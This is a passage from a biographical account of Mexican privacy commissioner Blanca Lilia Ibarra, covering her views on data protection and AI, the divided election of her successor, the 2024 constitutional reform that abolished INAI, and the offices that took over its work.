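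In 2019 she concentrated on criminals and users' habits, but by 2022 she was paying more attention to companies and governments. In her chair's message in the February newsletter, she warned of "severe risks to privacy given the massive flow of data". She also wanted the GPA to support digital innovation while protecting human rights, and promised to act as an impartial facilitator.

Ibarra opened her April 2022 article by saying that she was "not against technology and innovation". She objected that technology companies profit from the overuse of personal data to predict behaviour, drawing on Shoshana Zuboff's account of "surveillance capitalism" and on the philosopher Carissa Véliz. Véliz argues that privacy protects autonomy, because people whom others watch and influence cannot decide freely. Ibarra added that extreme surveillance by companies or the state leads towards authoritarianism.

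Critics often say that the law has failed to keep up with technology. Ibarra answered that the main principles of privacy are old, tracing them from an American legal article of 1890 through the OECD's guidelines of 1980 to the Council of Europe's data protection convention of 1981. She thought people should ask instead whether developers were willing to respect those principles. She proposed a "virtuous triangle" for organisations:

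- **Compliance with the law.** This is the compulsory minimum, and authorities should punish companies that fall short of it.
- **Ethics.** Companies should have codes of ethics, committees to discuss difficult decisions, compliance officers and anonymous channels for complaints.
- **Self-regulation.** Companies should accept duties beyond the law, for example by obtaining security certificates or adopting codes for their industry.

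Under the first heading she put most weight on privacy by design and by default, a principle she took from Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario. Engineers build the protection into a system from the start, and the most private settings apply unless the user changes them. An organisation can document this with an impact assessment, in which it identifies the risks to people before it starts processing their data. Mexican law required public bodies, but not private companies, to carry out such an assessment before introducing a system that used personal data intensively.

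The triangle is weakest where it depends on companies' goodwill. Ibarra conceded that neither legislation nor self-regulation had yet made organisations respect privacy, and she asked why ethics had needed regulation if companies were ethical. But she left the voluntary rule on impact assessments as it was, describing it as self-regulation. She also offered no evidence for her claim that ethical companies earn more in the long run. If that were clearly true, companies would have less reason to overuse data as she described.

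Her case for international standards is stronger. A customer who buys from a company in another country depends on that company's practices and on a foreign legal system. If something goes wrong, regulators in the two countries may struggle to work together because their powers stop at the border. She wanted countries to start from principles they already shared, and admitted that the GPA was moving too slowly on this.

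In the article, Ibarra also proposed that governments protect the autonomy of data protection authorities, which was under debate in Mexico because of López Obrador's plan for INAI, and create public cybersecurity agencies. Mexico had security rules for personal data and for telecommunications, but she wanted one body to lead policy across sectors and educate the public. As an example of the danger, she cited malware that could add fake cancerous nodules to medical scans.

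At a 2023 Senate forum on the seventieth anniversary of women's suffrage, she argued that women could not have safe political spaces unless the state protected their personal data. She described digital violence as a weapon for limiting women's political careers and attributed attacks on their privacy to stereotypes that women are unfit for power, according to Vocero. Her earlier warnings about social media had been less specific about who was at risk and what they stood to lose.

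In August 2024 she called for stricter rules, telling Olguín (2024) in *Entrevista / Blanca Lilia Ibarra (Comisionada Presidenta del INAI)* that Mexico should demand more of "sujetos obligados" (obligated parties) to make data protection and access to information more effective. In Mexican transparency law, the expression refers mainly to public authorities, so she was probably not withdrawing her earlier support for self-regulation by companies. The headline still gave her title as president, eight months after her term ended.

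### Artificial intelligence

Ibarra has few known statements on AI under her own name. She did not mention it in her February 2022 message and mentioned it once in the April article, writing that privacy must come first "especially when implementing artificial intelligence, big data, and virtual reality". We can fairly conclude from this that she thought AI called for particular care and that privacy by design should apply to it. It does not show what she thought about regulating AI models, automated decisions or the use of personal data to train AI.

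INAI and the Global Privacy Assembly (GPA) published much more on the subject while she led them. In an unsigned text about its 2021 assembly, the GPA listed AI and automated decision-making among the technologies that made ethical data management "imperative", and called for a robust legal framework compatible with international standards.

The longest of these texts is the chair's message in the May 2022 issue of the Global Privacy Assembly's *Newsletter* (2022), which INAI issued in its own name. INAI warned that algorithms that make decisions without human intervention could discriminate, spread misinformation or damage privacy. It described facial recognition surveillance as a possible risk to democracy, a sharper warning than the newsletter's later summary of the Istanbul resolution. It recommended assessing risks, using technologies that limit the exposure of personal data, and applying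 existing guidance from the GPA, UNESCO, the OECD and others.

Two later messages were unsigned. In the September 2022 issue of the Global Privacy Assembly's *Newsletter* (2022), the writer cited a UNESCO report to argue that biased training data and algorithms could reinforce harmful stereotypes about women, and objected that most data protection laws did not treat gender as sensitive information. In the July 2023 issue of the *Newsletter* (2023), the writer used Amazon's hiring algorithm as an example and argued that, to avoid perpetuating unfair bias, algorithms should be transparent, explainable and fair, and people should not leave ethical decisions entirely to machines. The writer added that governments would need rules that anticipate problems as well as correct them.

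Ibarra may have written or approved some of these messages. The one from May 2022 recommends building in protection "by design and by default", as her article had a month earlier. But that idea was common among privacy regulators, so the overlap is weak evidence that she wrote the message. The chair's message of February 2023 was on behalf of INAI's commissioners as a group, which suggests that the newsletter's opening page was often an institutional text.

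None of these messages dealt with generative AI in any detail. Haksoo Ko, head of South Korea's data protection authority, discussed it more fully in the July 2023 issue. He wanted regulators to establish where personal data enters the process of building and using an AI model, and whether developers have anonymised it. He thought they might have to reinterpret purpose limitation, the principle that an organisation should use data only for the purposes for which it was collected.

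INAI also produced practical guidance for Mexico. According to Padilla (2025), in *MBA Miriam Padilla*, Miriam Padilla, an engineer who worked there, led its recommendations on handling personal data when using AI as part of her work on privacy in the private sector. Luis Ricardo Sánchez Hernández, INAI's director of regulation and consultation, took part in working groups on AI legislation organised by Senator Alejandra Lagunes. He concluded that, to deal with AI, Mexico had to reform its data protection law for private companies, Vocero reported. Ibarra is not known to have made such a definite legislative demand about AI, but she had noted in 2022 that the same law left companies free to decide whether to assess the risks of a new system.

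## The end of INAI and her public activity since December 2023

### A divided vote on her successor

Ibarra's term as president ended on 10 December 2023, and the four remaining commissioners met that day to elect a successor from among themselves. Adrián Alcalá Méndez, Josefina Román Vergara and Norma Julieta del Río had all said they wanted the job. In October, Vocero had reported that columnists saw only Alcalá and del Río as suitable, partly because their terms as commissioners ran to 2027, and that most preferred del Río for her combative defence of the institute.

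Del Río withdrew at the start of the session and announced that she would vote for Román. She accused INAI of ignoring complaints and audits, and said she would not endorse people without "sufficient ethical and moral solvency", evidently meaning Alcalá, the only other candidate.

Press accounts of the vote for INAI's new president differ. *INAI appoints Adrián Alcalá as new president for three years* (The Yucatan Times) reported that Alcalá and Román tied in four successive rounds until Ibarra used the president's casting vote for Alcalá. Vocero (2023) reported that Ibarra and Román voted for Alcalá and del Río voted against him.

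The two versions are consistent if they describe different stages of the session. A tie among four voters means two votes each, presumably Ibarra and Alcalá against del Río and Román. The two-to-one count probably comes from a final vote to confirm the result, in which Román accepted that she had lost and Alcalá did not vote on his own election.

Ibarra said she had compared the three candidates' programmes and wanted someone suited to the institute's situation. She pointed to Alcalá's ten years at INAI, where he had risen from a technical post to commissioner. She effectively made the choice herself, and half of the Plenary had opposed Alcalá in every round.

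The commissioners were still quarrelling the following summer. An opinion column in El Economista (2024) described a dispute over Ibarra's trip to New York for a United Nations forum on sustainable development. UNESCO had invited her, and she asked INAI to pay only for her accommodation and meals. Del Río refused to approve the trip, citing the government's criticism of "unnecessary travel". In response, Ibarra proposed investigating every official trip the commissioners had made, including who had gone with them. Del Río accepted, but asked who would carry out the investigation.

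According to the same column, an INAI employee had accused two former heads of administration, both Ibarra's appointees, of corruption. The columnist reported no finding against either man and no such accusation against Ibarra. The federal audit office was reviewing the institute's 2023 travel spending at the time. The dispute came at a bad time because Congress was about to decide whether INAI should exist.

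### The constitutional reform

López Obrador had dropped his 2021 plan to absorb INAI, but on 5 February 2024 he sent Congress a constitutional amendment to abolish INAI and six other bodies, including the competition and telecommunications regulators. An amendment needs two thirds of the votes in each chamber and the approval of most state congresses. Peña (2025), a researcher at El Colegio de Sonora, links the amendment's passage to the political situation after the June 2024 elections, which Morena and its allies won by a wide margin.

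In July 2024, Ibarra called for an "open parliament" to debate the institute's future, according to El Universal's *Comisionada del INAI propone un Parlamento Abierto para debatir el futuro* (2024). She had promoted this kind of public consultation at the Congress Channel. She also wanted the government and legislators to weigh INAI's cost against its benefits to society.

By 24 August her language was sharper. She told Olguín that the reform was "regressive", undemocratic and below Mexico's existing institutional standards. She spoke as an ordinary commissioner, although the headline called her president. *Entrevista / Adrián Alcalá* (Aristegui, 2024), from the same day, and INAI's last annual report (INAI, 2024) both identify Alcalá as president.

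In calling the reform "regressive", she returned to the progressivity argument she had made as INAI's president. This objection is serious because the reform removed an independent body without replacing it with another. Her description of it as "undemocratic" is harder to defend, since López Obrador had published the plan four months before the election and voters could take it into account. She may have meant that Congress was going ahead without the consultation she had asked for in July.

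INAI's commissioners also tried private persuasion, meeting Ricardo Monreal, Morena's leader in the lower house, in early November. He told them the institute could not be saved, according to El Universal's *Imposible que INAI se salve; buscan como liquidar o trasladar a trabajadores* (2024). All four commissioners had criticised the reform by then, according to El Heraldo de México (2024), so Ibarra and del Río agreed on this point.

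The amendment then passed quickly:

- **Chamber of Deputies.** Deputies approved it in November by 347 votes to 128, according to La Razón's *Diputados avalan en lo general desaparición del INAI y otros seis órganos* (2024).
- **Senate.** The vote on the detailed text was 86 to 40, two more than the two thirds required, in Puntualizando's *Senado turna a congresos estatales extinción del Inai y seis órganos autónomos*.
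- **State congresses.** Jalisco TV reported that 19 had ratified it when the Senate declared it valid. It needed 17.

The government published the amendment on 20 December 2024, under López Obrador's successor, Claudia Sheinbaum.

Morena defended the reform mainly on grounds of efficiency. According to Reacción Informativa's *Falso que con reforma de simplificación orgánica esté en riesgo la transparencia* (2024), the deputy Claudia Rivera Vivanco said that it would make better use of public money, strengthen institutions and avoid duplication. Global Press (2025) reported that another deputy, Graciela Domínguez Nava, later denied any "historic setback" and recalled the corruption scandals of earlier governments.

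Savings were plausible, since existing offices would absorb much of the work. The claim of duplication is weaker, because no other federal body decided information appeals. Several of the scandals happened while Mexico had a transparency institute, which shows that such a body cannot prevent corruption, but the scandals are a poor reason to let the government review its own decisions to withhold information.

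Critics focused on that loss of independence. Guzmán García (2025), in *Retos en la garantía de derechos humanos frente a la desaparición*, credited INAI with technical specialisation and independent supervision of government decisions. ITEI (2024), Jalisco's transparency institute, called the reform contrary to federalism, democracy and the rule of law. ITEI had a direct interest in the matter because the amendment also abolished the state institutes.

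### INAI's last weeks

The amendment gave Congress 90 days to write the laws that would replace INAI, which kept working in the meantime. The draft transparency law appeared in the Senate's gazette on 21 February 2025. The free-expression group Artículo 19 proposed improvements to it in *Opinión técnica para la inclusión de elementos fundamentales en las leyes secundarias* (2025). The Senate passed the package on 4 March, eleven days after the draft appeared, which left little time to consider the proposals.

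In late February, the commissioners went to the Chamber of Deputies to ask for severance money for their staff. Alcalá said that INAI had set aside 96 million pesos for its career civil servants and wanted 77 million for other employees (Maldonado, 2025, *INAI pidieron indemnización de trabajadores*).

According to Gómez Leyva (2025), in *Hoy será la última sesión del INAI*, the institute had planned its final session for 19 March. That day, employees demanding compensation protested and blocked the avenue outside the headquarters for more than ten hours. *Diputados votarán leyes secundarias que eliminarán al INAI* (Aristegui, 2025) reported that Ibarra announced that they had won. Raquel Buenrostro, the minister for anti-corruption and good governance, had agreed that INAI could pay them.

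Milenio's *Trabajadores del INAI recibirán compensación tras acuerdo con secretaria Anticorrupción* gives a fuller account, in which three commissioners announced the deal together. Del Río said she had taken the minister's call, and Román explained that workers would receive three months' pay plus 20 days for each year since the career service began, without having to resign. Milenio listed Román twice and left out Ibarra, presumably by mistake. Alcalá, who had stayed inside with the protesters, said in a video that the proposal had come from his office. Ibarra therefore helped announce the deal, but nothing in these reports shows that she negotiated it.

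The deputies passed the laws on 20 March, the last of the 90 days. The Diario Oficial de la Federación (2025), the government gazette, published them that evening. INAI held its last session the same day, and Buenrostro's ministry took over the building.

The dissolution cut Ibarra's term short by only about five weeks. According to the Senado de la República, senators elected her for seven years on 25 April 2018, a day earlier than press reports suggested, so her term would have ended in late April 2025. Alcalá and del Río each lost roughly two years, so she had much less at stake personally than they did when she opposed the reform.

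### Who took over the work

Mexico now divides INAI's work among many offices. Salvatierra and Guevara (2026), in *El nuevo modelo de acceso a la información pública en México*, a guide for the research organisation Fundar, count about 270 authorities in place of INAI and the 32 state institutes. At federal level, the office that hears an appeal depends on who refused the information:

| Who refused | Who hears the appeal |
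|---|---|
| Federal executive | Transparencia para el Pueblo ("Transparency for the People"), part of the anti-corruption ministry |
| Chamber of Deputies | The chamber's internal comptroller |
| Federal courts | The judiciary's control and discipline body |
| Federal prosecution service | Its internal control office |
| Political parties | The internal comptroller of the National Electoral Institute |
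| Trade unions | A federal labour conciliation centre or tribunal, depending on the union |

Under the new system, each branch of government reviews its own refusals to release information, so no ministry has to give orders to Congress or the courts. This makes Ibarra's concern about independence more pressing, because one official from the branch that withheld the information now decides each case, instead of a Plenary voting in public.

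The anti-corruption ministry also took over data protection in the private sector, including the power to sanction companies. The ministry and the internal control offices split responsibility for protecting personal data held by public bodies, much as they do for information appeals.

Much of the appeal procedure survived. People still have fifteen days to appeal, and the authority has forty days to rule, which it can extend by twenty. The authority must still correct mistakes in how people present their case, and public bodies still cannot challenge rulings against them. Salvatierra and Guevara also welcome a longer list of information that public bodies must publish without waiting for a request.

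They are more worried about what officials may now withhold. The grounds for secrecy rose from 13 to 17, and the law introduced two terms, "interest of the state" and "social peace", that no Mexican law defines. It also weakened the exception that had opened up files on corruption. Officials can now keep such a file closed until someone has proved the corruption, which could take years. Offices also no longer have to compile a table or dataset on request, which particularly affects journalists and researchers.

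The federal authority has also lost the power to take over important appeals from the states. INAI probably used that power in the Mexico City trafficking case on which Ibarra proposed a ruling. Someone challenging a state authority's decision today could take it to Transparencia para el Pueblo only if the information concerned federal money.

The other route is an amparo suit before specialised courts, which the judiciary's governing council set up in Aguascalientes in June 2025. Judges are more independent than a ministry's staff, so this is a real safeguard. But court cases are slower and more formal than appeals to INAI were, and people may need a lawyer because the judge does not correct their mistakes.

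The changeover interrupted the right to appeal. Transparencia para el Pueblo officially began work on 12 May 2025, and the authorities suspended appeals until 5 June for the executive and 18 June for Congress and the courts. The first rulings came in early June, so for more than two months nobody at federal level was overruling refusals, much as in the spring and summer of 2023.

The change took longer in the states. As of 10 December 2025, roughly half still had their old institutes, some of which were about to close. In Puebla, one of the faster states, the congress approved the abolition of the state institute, the successor to Ibarra's old commission, in May 2025. The congress passed a new transparency law in July, and the state comptroller took over the institute's work.

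Salvatierra and Guevara assess the system mainly by its rules. They do not report how often the new authorities order an office to release information, which would be the best test of whether the loss of independence has changed the results. They urge people to use the system because using it will expose its faults. They also note that the previous system took more than twenty years to mature.

### After the institute

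Ibarra's one known public appearance after INAI closed was a talk called "Transparency with a social sense" on 27 May 2025 at the electoral institute of Chiapas, in southern Mexico. The title matches a principle in the new transparency law. As Salvatierra and Guevara explain it, authorities should make useful information on priority subjects accessible to everyone, taking account of people's social and cultural conditions.

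She had called the reform regressive nine months earlier, but no account of what she said in the talk has come to light, so it is unclear whether she defended this part of the law, criticised it or simply explained it. As of December 2026, no later column, book, teaching post or public office of hers is known.
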